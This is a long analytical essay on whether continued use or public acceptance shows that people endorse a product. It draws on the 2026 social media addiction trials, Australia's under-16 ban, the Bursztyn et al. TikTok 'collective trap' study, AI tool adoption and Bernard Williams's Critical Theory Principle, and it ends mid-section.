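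### The trials of 2026

Section 230 of a 1996 US federal law makes it difficult to sue platforms over what their users post, so lawyers for young users have sued over the design of the products instead. They object to features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and infinite scroll, which keeps loading content so that a page has no end. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

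In the first of these cases to reach trial, in Los Angeles, a young woman known as K.G.M. claimed that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had damaged her mental health. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

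In June the judge was still considering Meta's and YouTube's requests for a new trial (MyNewsLA, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). The companies failed to get the verdict overturned (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both then appealed in July, Meta first (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026) and YouTube a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). News reports at the end of October mentioned no decision on either appeal.

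The New Mexico case bears more directly on public acceptance, because the state accused Meta of deceiving people. On 24 March a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and misled the public about risks to young users' mental health and the risk of sexual exploitation, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* reports that the jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, a total of $375 million.

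In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, ruled that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance, the legal term for something that harms the wider community. He wrote that "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even where this harmed teenagers. He compared Meta to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its walls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). He ordered the company to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment, bringing the total to $942 million.

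Biedscheid also ordered Meta to limit how long teenagers in the state use Facebook and Instagram each month, restrict notifications and control adults' contact with minors more tightly for five years, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. But he declined to order changes to the recommendation algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, citing Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. He also held that a children's privacy law prevented him from ordering stricter age checks. Meta said it would appeal, and the state's attorney general expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

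Meta agreed to the largest sum connected with young users on 26 August, when it settled with 52 attorneys general several days into a federal trial in California. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the amount at $17.1 billion, while other accounts give figures up to or slightly above $18 billion. Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. Part of the deal depended on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, such as limits on daily screen time, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026).

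In October, a New Mexico judge issued an even larger order, for $25 billion, in a separate case that had little to do with adolescents. A jury had found that Meta misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech. The case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and Meta said it would appeal.

A second Los Angeles trial, over the claims of two more teenagers, ended during jury selection when Snap settled with both of them, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports. Meta, TikTok and YouTube also settled with both. Thousands of other cases remain, and families have brought similar cases against makers of AI chatbots.

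A company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so the settlements prove little about what it did. The verdicts are better evidence, though they are under appeal and narrower than the headlines about them. The Los Angeles jury decided whether negligent design had harmed one woman, not how many teenagers Instagram harms, which a jury is not equipped to estimate. The New Mexico jury's finding that Meta misled the public would still matter even if scientists concluded that the average harm was small.

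### Age limits

On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding social media accounts. The law makes the platforms responsible for compliance, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for systematic failures. In June 2026, the government announced plans to double the maximum fine.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published its first results on the country's social media ban for under-16s in July. Between December and March, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). But the share who used a platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Most children who had accounts before the law kept them or opened new ones, which the regulator blamed on weak age checks.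 *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that the same data showed no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots.

A study in the British Medical Journal found that a social media ban had no significant effect on whether young people used social media or for how long, according to Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026). Luke Wolfenden of the University of Newcastle in Australia, whose team followed 408 adolescents for three months, gave a similar account to the South Korean broadcaster SBS. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s still used a banned platform every week. Only 66 per cent had encountered an age check, and the most common kind asked them to type in their age, 정 and 신 report in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*.

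Three months is a short time to change a habit, and the Australian government has compared the law to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. Because most children stayed on the platforms, these results also cannot show whether leaving would improve mental health. The law may not last in its present form. Civil liberties campaigners and Reddit have challenged it in Australia's highest court, and parliament has been considering a bill that would make companies protect children from features such as infinite scroll.

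France, Spain, India and Britain are among the countries following Australia with their own laws without waiting for better results, though they have had mixed success. All fifty American states have introduced measures to restrict or regulate minors' access to social media, but courts have blocked many of them. In a survey of 9,750 American adults in May and June 2026, nearly six in ten supported banning under-16s from social media, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16*.

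### The dispute over harm to adolescents

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt has made the best-known case that social media seriously harms adolescents. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024) he points out that depression and anxiety among American teenagers rose sharply after about 2012, as smartphones and social media became part of their daily lives. Girls, who use visual platforms such as Instagram heavily, fared worst. He thinks phones have displaced sleep and time with friends, and that platforms expose children to constant comparison and judgement.

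Timing alone is weak evidence, because many things changed in those years. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, which let Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that did not yet. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health. This is good evidence of cause and effect, but it comes from college students using an early version of Facebook, which had no infinite feed of short videos.

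Other researchers find associations that are small or inconsistent. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 1 is a perfect relationship. The psychologist Candice Odgers, in criticising Haidt, has argued that such correlations might arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. She also argues that his account could distract people from other causes of distress.

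Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge reply that Orben and Przybylski combined social media with television and other technology, and boys with girls. Haidt and Twenge found considerably stronger associations when they looked only at girls and social media. A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a platform made 20 teenagers in every 1,000 severely depressed and did nothing to the other 980, the average change would be tiny, but most parents would want to know about it. Researchers who doubt Haidt's account can accept this and still ask for evidence that such a group exists and that the platform caused its problems.

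Haidt also doubts that experiments on individuals can measure the main effect. A girl who gives up Instagram while all her friends stay on it may feel left out, and her reaction is weak evidence of how she would feel if none of them used it. The Australian law might eventually provide a better test, if it keeps enough children off the platforms.

*Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the whole population. The committee recognised that platforms can hurt some young people and help others, and it recommended design standards and better access to company data. The companies are therefore partly responsible for the uncertainty, because their records of what teenagers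 see would help resolve it but access to them is limited.

In 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, advised that nobody could yet conclude that social media was safe enough for children. He cited research in which adolescents who used it for more than three hours a day had about twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. In 2024 he asked Congress to require warning labels like those on cigarettes. His position was compatible with that of the Academies' committee. He wanted evidence of safety before trusting the product, as Yandell Henderson had with leaded gasoline in 1925, while the committee was asking whether anyone had established harm.

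### Why the sequence differs from tobacco

Scientists agreed that cigarettes were harmful years before the public did, and the fraud judgment came four decades after the Surgeon General's report. But most American adults had a negative view of social media by 2020, and governments and juries acted in 2025 and 2026, while researchers were still arguing over whether the average harm to adolescents is large, small or close to zero. Internazionale quotes one of the doubters, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, as seeing a "wide gap" between public perception and the trends in the data.

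Social media is a weaker example than cigarettes of a public that accepted a bad product until independent research exposed it. Some people turned against the platforms over politics and privacy. If the sceptical researchers are right, many people now overestimate the danger to teenagers, and their opinion of the platforms is as unreliable as it was when they were enthusiastic. Legislators can still have good reasons to act before scientists agree, especially to protect children.

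Opinion and law have turned against social media companies, but use of their platforms has not fallen in the same way. Pew found in 2025 that about seven in ten American adults used Facebook, a larger share than thought well of technology companies in 2019.

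## Does continued use show that people accept a product?

A company as widely used as Facebook can claim that the public has accepted its product. Economists have a more rigorous version of this argument, called revealed preference. People can say anything in a survey, but when they spend money or time on a product, they give up something else for it, which shows that they would rather have the product than go without.

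People may keep using a product they object to because stopping would be worse. A smoker who quits has to endure withdrawal, and a student who leaves Instagram may miss plans her friends make there. Continued use shows that people prefer the product to the alternative, but that alternative may be a bad one that the product itself created.

### Regret and the price at the pump

Slovic noted that many smokers regret having started. A smoker can say she would not start again and then buy a pack on the way home without contradicting herself. The purchase shows that she prefers a cigarette to an evening of craving. Her regret is about a choice she can no longer make, between never starting and smoking for thirty years.

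A low price can also keep people buying something they do not endorse. When American filling stations sold both leaded and unleaded gasoline, leaded was usually a little cheaper, and some drivers put it in cars built for unleaded to save money, even though it ruined their catalytic converters. They may have had no opinion on whether lead was safe, and the children who breathed their exhaust had no part in the purchase.

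### Leaving TikTok alone or together

Social media adds a further complication, because what a person loses by leaving depends on who else stays. People are in a collective trap when they use a product because others do, but would prefer that nobody had it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for such a trap among American college students. Their main results come from a survey of 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users in the summer of 2023.

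The researchers first asked what payment each student would need to deactivate the app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they had a computer draw a sum at random. A selected student could deactivate the app and collect that sum only if it was higher than the amount they had named. Naming a higher amount could not increase the payment, so students who exaggerated could only miss a deal they would have liked. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) uses a similar method to price a month without Instagram, with a list of cash offers, any of which might turn out to be real.

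The researchers then described a much larger study, which they would run if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. They asked what payment each student would need to leave if all the other participants had also received an offer to leave. Finally, they asked whether each student, if given the decision, would keep the app running or deactivate it for all participants, including themselves. The researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to make up for their loss, so nobody needed to keep the app on for the others' sake.

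A separate group answered the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps, which are useful whether or not a person's friends use them. The table shows users' average answers, with a minus sign where they would pay to make something happen.

| | TikTok | Instagram | Navigation apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Payment needed if others also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
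| Payment needed for everyone to leave | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Share who valued everyone's leaving above the app | 60% | 46% | 26% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% | 5% |

About 90 per cent of TikTok and Instagram users wanted to be paid to deactivate their accounts if other people kept theirs. But on average, users would have paid to have everyone deactivate, themselves included. Students who did not use TikTok felt even more strongly, and 83 per cent of them would have paid something to have others deactivate their accounts.

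### How one person can have both prices

A student whose answers matched the TikTok averages would pay $24 to have everyone on her campus, herself included, stop using TikTok. If her wellbeing on a campus without TikTok counts as zero, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. She would need to be paid $55 to quit TikTok while everyone else kept using it, so being the only one without it is worth $55 less, or −$79. The other averages fill in the rest of the grid, which follows one for two consumers in an early version of Bursztyn and colleagues' paper.

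| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have left |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −$24 | $39 |
| She does not | −$79 | $0 |

Suppose a TikTok user is $24 worse off than she would be if TikTok did not exist. If she quit alone, she would be $79 worse off, so she would want $55 to quit. If everyone quit with her, her $24 loss would disappear, so she would pay up to $24 for that to happen. Her tastes are the same in both cases. An economist who knew only that she wanted $55 to quit would wrongly conclude that TikTok makes her better off.

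The grid also shows why a pact to quit might not last. Once the other students had left, she could gain $39 by going back. She does better by using TikTok whatever the others do, but if they all use it, each ends up at −$24 instead of zero. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Bursztyn and colleagues think it may describe their results, perhaps because students enjoy being among the few who know the latest trends.

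The researchers asked users who preferred a world without the app why they kept using it. Among these users, 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out. A third of those on TikTok mentioned addiction, compared with 11 per cent on Instagram.

A company can therefore gain users by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's messaging service, which shows texts from other phones in green bubbles instead of blue ones. Some teenagers may want an iPhone mainly to avoid the stigma of a green bubble. Sales won this way are poor evidence that customers are glad the product exists.

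### How much the experiment proves

The answers about navigation apps weaken the most striking result. Users of these apps also gave a much lower value for everyone leaving ($17) than for leaving alone ($49), although hardly anyone feels left out for not using one. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people may dislike large technology companies or other people's phone use. If such attitudes, or the wording of the question, lowered the social media answers by the same $32, removing that effect would raise the average value of everyone leaving to about $8 for TikTok and $26 for Instagram. The average user would then be glad that both existed.

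The claim that these platforms make their average user worse off is thus fragile. A much safer conclusion is that the payment users would require to leave alone overstates what the platforms are worth to them. The gap between the payments for leaving alone and leaving together was $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram, compared with $32 for navigation apps. Users' valuations also varied widely, and the median Instagram user still valued keeping the platform at about $10.

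More of the students who used TikTok chose a four-week shutdown than preferred a world without the app, perhaps because they wanted a break from it without losing it for good. But this can't explain the Instagram result, where more users preferred a world without the app than chose a shutdown.

The sample may also have exaggerated discontent. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Among the Instagram users, 57 per cent of those who agreed preferred a world without Instagram, but so did a large minority (39 per cent) of those who refused.

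The researchers never ran the campus-wide shutdown, because they did not recruit enough students at any university. They acknowledge that their instructions came close to deception. Students in the Instagram survey gave the shutdown, on average, a 45 per cent chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely put a lower value on Instagram, which suggests that doubts about the shutdown did not cause the negative answers.

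In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief on the experiment, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues acknowledge that college students do not represent all users. They expect similar traps elsewhere, though of different sizes. In a smaller survey of American adults, 44 per cent of owners of luxury-brand goods said they would prefer a world without those brands. That question involved no money, and some may have given that answer to avoid looking vain.

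### What people learned by leaving Facebook

People may also overvalue a product because they have forgotten what life is like without it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) by randomly choosing some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The median user wanted about $100 to do so. Bursztyn and colleagues suspect this figure is higher than theirs partly because Allcott and colleagues recruited through Facebook advertisements, which reached more active users.

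People who left Facebook for the experiment spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They reported greater wellbeing and held less polarised political views, but knew less about the news. Afterwards, they used Facebook much less than the comparison group and asked for less money to give it up again.

If their original price had accurately measured what Facebook did for them, four weeks away should not have lowered it. Some people had probably misjudged how much they would miss it. Leaving may also have broken a habit, in which case the original price partly reflected the difficulty of stopping. But the later price is not necessarily correct either. Someone who has lost touch with a group of friends on Facebook has less to go back to, so they will value it less.

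In the larger experiment before the 2020 election, leaving Facebook made people feel only slightly better. A user could reasonably decide that the improvement was not worth missing the news or a party invitation.

### The case for trusting what people do

Defenders of revealed preference can reasonably reply that a student loses nothing by telling a researcher she would prefer a world without Instagram, and that saying so may make her sound thoughtful. Bursztyn and colleagues tried to meet this objection by attaching money to the choice, but they admit that each student had only a small chance of deciding for everyone, so a student who noticed this could express disapproval of TikTok at almost no expected cost.

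Some smokers may also tell pollsters they regret starting because they think they should, since smoking was once glamorous but later became something to apologise for. The same may be true of students in 2023, who had grown up with news reports that social media was harming them. People's actions are the best evidence that their regret is sincere, and most smokers had tried to quit.

Users also get benefits that they may overlook when a researcher asks them to imagine life without a product. Some of the students who wanted Instagram gone still used it to run a business or follow the news. Even if the experiment's estimate for TikTok is correct, 40 per cent of users did not want everyone to leave. A company could fairly cite its product's popularity as evidence that the product gives many people something they want, but that is a weaker claim than saying the public accepts it.

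### When use is informative

Use is good evidence that a product benefits its users if they can easily stop, have a decent alternative, are not addicted, and would not be worse off after quitting because others still use it. They also need to know about any serious harm, because people can't accept a danger that the maker has hidden from them. Navigation apps meet these conditions fairly well. Smoking is poor evidence of acceptance because it is addictive. Buying leaded gasoline was also poor evidence, because for most of the twentieth century drivers who disliked lead could find little gasoline without it.

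Continued use of social media is poor evidence of acceptance, mainly because users depend on one another. Companies can also make leaving harder than it needs to be. *Available but Not Usable* (2026) compared the steps for deleting an account on several platforms. TikTok's process was short, while Instagram placed the control deep in its account settings and prominently offered temporary deactivation as an alternative. One participant considered deactivating but then deleted the account. Such obstacles may keep some people from leaving, but they matter much less than losing contact with friends.

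A product that meets every condition may still harm people who do not use it, and its popularity with users cannot show that non-users accept it.

### The same test for AI tools

An AI assistant seems less likely than Instagram to trap its users, because it can draft a letter equally well whether or not their friends have one. Economists have asked Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. But this is like asking students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok while other students stay on it. A worker might demand a large payment because her colleagues would still have the tools and she would look slow beside them, but much less if they all gave up the tools together.

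An experiment with parents of teenagers offers some evidence of this kind of pressure in education. Parents were willing to pay over 60 per cent more for AI tools when 80 per cent of their children's peers used them than when 20 per cent did. Learning about possible long-term harm to cognitive skills made parents more worried and more inclined to support a ban on AI in education for all students, but did little to reduce their demand for the tools. These parents resemble the students who would pay to have TikTok shut down but would want to be paid to quit it on their own.

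In *The Comparative Trap*, Zhang and Lee (2026) analysed answers from 396 Chinese users of generative AI. Those more inclined to compare themselves with others reported more problematic use, partly through a fear of missing out. The statistical model is consistent with competition driving some use, but it cannot rule out that heavy use makes people compare themselves more.

AI tools can also affect students who avoid them. In interviews for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), students described asking classmates for help and receiving ChatGPT's answers. One said, "Even if I don't use it, I definitely still indirectly use it." A student who valued working through problems with friends may have lost that even if she never opened an account.

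People can also disapprove of a product that is widely used. In the experiment in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people gave up something of their own to punish peers who had used language models, and punished heavier users more. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a survey, from before and after the boom. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 per cent. But the questions concerned uses such as deciding whom to hire or which prisoners to release, so people who gave that answer might still have accepted using a chatbot to write emails.

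Even a user who is free to leave and feels no pressure from others chooses an assistant as a whole. Someone might pick Claude over ChatGPT because it writes better code or costs less, and never notice how either one handles a moral question. That person's use would be some evidence of what they think of the code or the price, but almost none of what they think of the values. People's choices would be better evidence about values if the assistants differed only in what they refuse or favour, and people knew about the difference.

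## When does the way acceptance was produced cancel its authority?

Use is often poor evidence that people accept a product, but some people sincerely believe what a company says about itself. Can the company appeal to that belief if the company itself produced it? The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) developed a principle for a similar problem about governments.

### Williams's demand on the state

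Williams thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic moral theory to capture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006). In politics, too, he looked for a standard that did not depend on a prior moral theory. His essay in the posthumous *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) starts from people's need for order and safety. A state is supposed to meet this need, but it can also terrorise the people it should protect. Those in power therefore have to explain to everyone they claim to rule why their rule solves this problem rather than adding to it. Williams calls this the Basic Legitimation Demand. Rulers can't meet it by pointing to their control, because being able to force people to obey does not give them the right to.

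The demand for justification arises when one party coerces another and also claims that the other would be wrong to fight back. Ancient Sparta made no such claim on the helots, a people it held in slavery. In at least one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the helots when taking office. A government that treats people as subjects with a duty to obey owes them a justification.

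People may accept a state's justification for its power only because the state has drilled them into accepting it. Williams's Critical Theory Principle addresses this case by holding that acceptance of a justification "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the ..." that the justification is supposed to support. The principle is named after a German tradition of social thought that studied how unjust societies come to seem fair to the people they disadvantage. Williams called the principle sound but admitted that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by".

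Williams had already set out a broader version in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), covering any two unequal parties in a society, such as two classes, or men and women. The stronger party tells, and may believe, a story that makes the inequality look fair, and the weaker party generally accepts it. If the stronger party's power is the basic cause of that acceptance, the acceptance does not make the arrangement legitimate, and the arrangement is to that extent unjust. He was more interested in the cases in which both parties believe the story.

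He also warned against inferring too much from who benefits. A belief can suit the powerful even if they didn't cause it, so anyone who applies the principle needs separate evidence of the cause. For example, smokers' doubts about the cancer studies suited the cigarette companies, but addiction and unsettled science could also have produced those doubts.

### How the test works

To find out whether a belief has this kind of origin, Williams asks whether the people who hold it would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it. If they judge it only by their present beliefs, almost any belief will pass, because those beliefs support one another. But the test adds little to an outsider's own opinion if the outsider judges by entirely different standards. Williams therefore imagines people who start from what they now believe and question it step by step.

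Suppose people at the bottom of a hierarchy believe it is just, but then realise they believe this only because people in the upper ranks taught them to. They see that their teachers' authority on the subject comes from the hierarchy itself, so the teaching is not independent evidence that the hierarchy is just. They also notice that the teachers owe their position to the hierarchy, which is a good explanation of why the teachers would believe and teach that it is just even if it were not. They then have no reason left to believe what they were taught.

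The same questions don't undermine pupils' acceptance of school mathematics, even though the law may have forced them to attend. A teacher has no obvious motive to teach Pythagoras's theorem unless it is true, and the lessons show pupils how to check it themselves.

### A smoker in 1960

A man who smoked a pack a day in 1960 might have read about the cancer studies but also known that the cigarette companies had set up a research committee with a scientist in charge. He might have concluded that the companies were honestly trying to find out whether cigarettes were dangerous, and that they were entitled to keep selling them in the meantime. The second belief is the kind that concerned Williams, because it justifies the companies' conduct to someone whom that conduct may harm.

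Now suppose the smoker learns that the companies announced the committee as part of a publicity campaign, and that its scientific head testified that very year that it had sponsored no studies of tobacco smoke. He would see that he had thought the committee was honest mainly because the companies told him so, and that they had a strong motive to say it even if cigarettes were deadly. He would very probably stop trusting the committee, and would then have no reason to think the companies were entitled to carry on as they were.

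The smoker would not have to give up everything the companies had encouraged him to believe. In 1960, for example, he would still be right to think that scientists had not yet agreed about smoking. He might also keep smoking, but he would at least know that nobody was honestly looking into the danger on his behalf.

His neighbour smokes the same brand but has never believed anything the companies say. Their reassurances did not produce his acceptance, so the test does not count against it. A third smoker dismisses the cancer studies because he can't bear the thought of quitting. He too might change his mind if he understood why he dismisses them, but the cause would be his own wish. One could argue that the companies sold him the addiction behind that wish. Still, a belief can fail the test without any company being to blame. Applying Williams's principle also requires showing that the company's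 power was the basic cause of the belief, and nobody can now show that for most individual smokers.

### A driver in 1950

The test gives no such result for a driver who fills his tank with leaded gasoline every week in 1950. He was nine when newspapers reported the deaths at Bayway, and nobody has ever told him that the fuel contains lead. He has no belief that leaded gasoline is safe, so it makes no sense to ask whether he would give that belief up.

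Williams noticed a similar gap in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the authorities condition and drug people so thoroughly that they never wonder whether the system is just. He thought a version of his principle would still condemn that society. But he saw little point in saying its victims had false beliefs about justice when they barely thought about the subject.

The driver is much freer than Huxley's characters and could have found the old newspaper stories in a library. But he hasn't accepted a justification for leaded gasoline either, because nobody has offered him one. If the Ethyl company claimed that his weekly purchases authorised its choice of additive, a critic could answer by pointing this out, without mentioning how the company had won the public over.

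Perhaps the driver does assume that somebody must have checked anything sold at every filling station. He might drop this assumption about gasoline if he learned that independent scientists never did the further research the 1926 committee had asked for. But he probably got the assumption mostly from years of buying milk and aspirin that did him no harm, and only a little from Ethyl. Unlike the smoker, he would change his mind because of what he had learned about gasoline, rather than about where his belief came from.

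He might have accepted leaded gasoline if someone had told him about the lead, as many public health officials did in the 1920s. But that wouldn't mean he had actually agreed to it.

### Can a belief's origin discredit it?

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to conclude that a belief is false because of how someone came to hold it. Williams accepts that a belief with a disreputable origin can still be true. His test is meant to show that people have lost their reason for a belief, not that the belief is wrong. If a dealer's word is your only reason for thinking a car is sound, and you find out that he says the same about every car, you no longer know whether this one is sound.

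Williams goes further when the belief concerns the justice of a system. Once people have no reason to accept the story that made a hierarchy look fair, he thinks they have reason to reject the hierarchy, because nothing now justifies the inequality. This step assumes that power over others needs a justification, so it does not apply to facts about health. When the smoker loses faith in the research committee, he loses his reason to think the companies are behaving properly, but he still needs the work of scientists like Doll and Hill to learn that cigarettes cause cancer.

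The principle also threatens to exclude too much, because nobody works out all their beliefs alone. Parents, teachers and newspapers have power over what people think, and the state runs many of the schools. If beliefs lost their standing whenever someone's power had helped produce them, even citizens who had learned at school to value democracy could not give their government any legitimacy by accepting it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to separate sound beliefs from distorted ones by asking what people could agree on in an ideal discussion, free of improper power. Williams replied that nobody can say in advance, for every discussion, which kinds of power are improper. Even a good argument has power over the person it convinces, and he called much successful education "a benign form of seduction". A belief that power helped form can pass his own test, so long as its holder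 still believes it after learning of that power's role.

Williams conceded that reasonable people may reject the ideal of openness behind the test. They may think no ambitious society could hold together if its members fully understood how it worked. He hoped they were wrong but did not claim to have proved it.

### Newey's power loops

In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops* (2019), the political philosopher Glen Newey doubts that Williams's test can sort good acceptance from bad. He takes the test to be whether citizens would still accept a regime without its force. If the state indoctrinated a woman when she was young, there are imaginable worlds without the indoctrination in which she rejects the regime and others in which she still accepts it, and it is unclear which of these worlds should count. Newey adds that compulsory schooling may also have taught her Boyle's law about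 gas pressure and volume, and this does not discredit the law.

The test in *Truth and Truthfulness* is what someone would do on learning where a belief came from, and Boyle's law is much less of a problem for it. The woman can learn that the state forced her to attend physics lessons and still check the law with a syringe and a pressure gauge. But this version also depends on what people would do in an imaginary situation, and a stubborn person might keep any belief regardless of what she learned about it. One could reply that she would have no good reason to keep it, but then someone has to decide what a good reason is, and Newey expects people to decide according to their existing politics.

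Newey's more basic worry is about circularity. He defines a power loop as a case where an authority tries to justify itself to people under its power, and the attempt is itself an instance of that power. The justification then raises the question it was supposed to settle. An example would be a state that uses its own schools to explain to children why they should obey it. The loop does not prove that the justification fails, but Newey thinks there is no neutral place outside politics from which to judge it. He points out that during the Troubles in Northern Ireland, people disagreed about whether nationalists and republicans were at war with the British state or were a minority it could rightfully govern, and that this disagreement was itself part of the conflict.

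This is a serious difficulty for a test of whole states, but less so for companies, because an outsider can often examine what they did. American courts did not owe their authority to cigarette makers and could force them to hand over documents. The committee that studied leaded gasoline in 1926 was less independent, since it relied on a test from Ethyl's laboratory.

Newey also grants that it is easy to imagine deception, drugs or brute force depriving people's assent of its power to legitimate. His doubts are mainly about subtler influences. The smoker in 1960 is an easy case if the companies deceived him. The driver is harder to classify, since he grew up with a product that everyone around him already took for granted.

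### Aytac's objection

Ugur Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the Critical Theory Principle is an epistemic standard, which concerns whether people have good grounds for their beliefs. It detects circular reasoning, as when people trust a ruler because the ruler has taught them to. Williams wanted the principle to reveal hidden domination, but Aytac argues that people can reason in a circle without anyone dominating them.

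Aytac imagines a ruler who discriminates against one group, the outsiders. This gives the other citizens, the insiders, a strong sense of belonging with the ruler, and they accept the ruler's claim to power out of loyalty. The story is plausible, since psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when the division between groups is minimal. Because the ruler's power produced the insiders' acceptance, the principle disqualifies it. Yet the ruler has coerced only the outsiders. The ruler may also share the insiders' bias and so see no more clearly than they do. Aytac compares the insiders to a citizen who becomes careless about her safety after hearing that the police have arrested an attacker. The police have influenced her beliefs without coercing her.

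Aytac proposes a narrower principle, under which people's acceptance would not count only if power alone produced it and the powerful had used that power on them, directly or indirectly. State censorship would still meet both conditions, because officials threaten the newspapers and readers lose information that the officials keep for themselves.

The insiders are a good counterexample if the principle is meant to test whether a state dominates someone, but a weaker one if it is meant to test whether their acceptance gives the ruler a right to rule. Even if nobody has wronged the insiders, it would be odd for the ruler to claim a mandate from loyalty won by persecuting their neighbours.

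Aytac's distinction also separates two cases that are alike under Williams's principle. Cigarette makers knew things about light cigarettes that smokers did not, and they profited from smokers' ignorance. But Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory was the main source of research on lead, may have believed everything he said about its safety. If so, he and the public shared a mistake, and it is harder to say that he dominated them. The public's confidence was still circular, because for decades almost nobody outside Kehoe's laboratory could check his findings. Williams says that when priests claim a source of knowledge that is closed to everyone else, one should ask what entitles them to claim it.

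### Does the principle apply to companies?

In the 2005 version of Williams's theory, a ruler has to justify both coercion and the claim that people would be wrong to resist it. A cigarette company can't arrest anyone for refusing to smoke. Edward Hall, in *Bernard Williams and the Basic Legitimation Demand*, interprets the demand as one that a state owes only to people from whom it claims allegiance. A company wants its customers' money and doesn't need their allegiance. Customers who dislike it can usually buy from someone else, and they don't need a theory of legitimacy to justify doing so. Even Aytac, who counts withholding information as indirect coercion, relies on an example in which the state has forced the press into silence. The tobacco companies had no power to censor the press, although fear of a lawsuit did lead CBS to delay broadcasting its interview with Jeffrey Wigand.

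Someone who refuses to extend Williams's principle to sellers can still hold companies to a strict standard, because the law already forbids sellers to defraud buyers. Newey remarks that lying seems to destroy the basis on which people can act together, but doubts that one can demand honesty of a political association as one can of a vendor. If he is right, a cigarette company must meet a stricter standard of honesty under ordinary commercial law than a state must under political theory. Extending the principle might also mean questioning the legitimacy of every successful advertisement.

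The main argument for extending Williams's test comes from its 2002 version, which requires only that one party in a society have more power than another. Williams based that version on people's interest in not being in someone else's power, especially when they don't recognise it. Freedom to leave doesn't fully protect this interest, because customers who don't know about a danger have no reason to leave. Tobacco companies kept some smokers this way, when those smokers switched to light cigarettes instead of quitting.

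Customers can also find it hard to leave, as many smokers and social network users do, and the children who breathed leaded exhaust were never customers. A company whose decisions affect people in these ways has power closer to a government's, though it seldom tells them they would be wrong to resist.

These arguments support holding companies to the standard for governments, but only in some cases. A company that only sells a product does not need a mandate, and courts can judge its honesty under fraud law. But a company that says public acceptance entitles it to decide something for everyone is claiming the kind of authority that governments claim. It then owes people the same kind of justification, and it cannot support its claim with acceptance that it won by hiding the facts.

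### Consent, and theories that do without it

Consent theories such as Locke's offer a more direct way to reject acceptance won by deception. Hall describes a strict version by the philosopher A. John Simmons, who argues that a state is legitimate only if people have actually consented to it and concludes that no existing state is legitimate.

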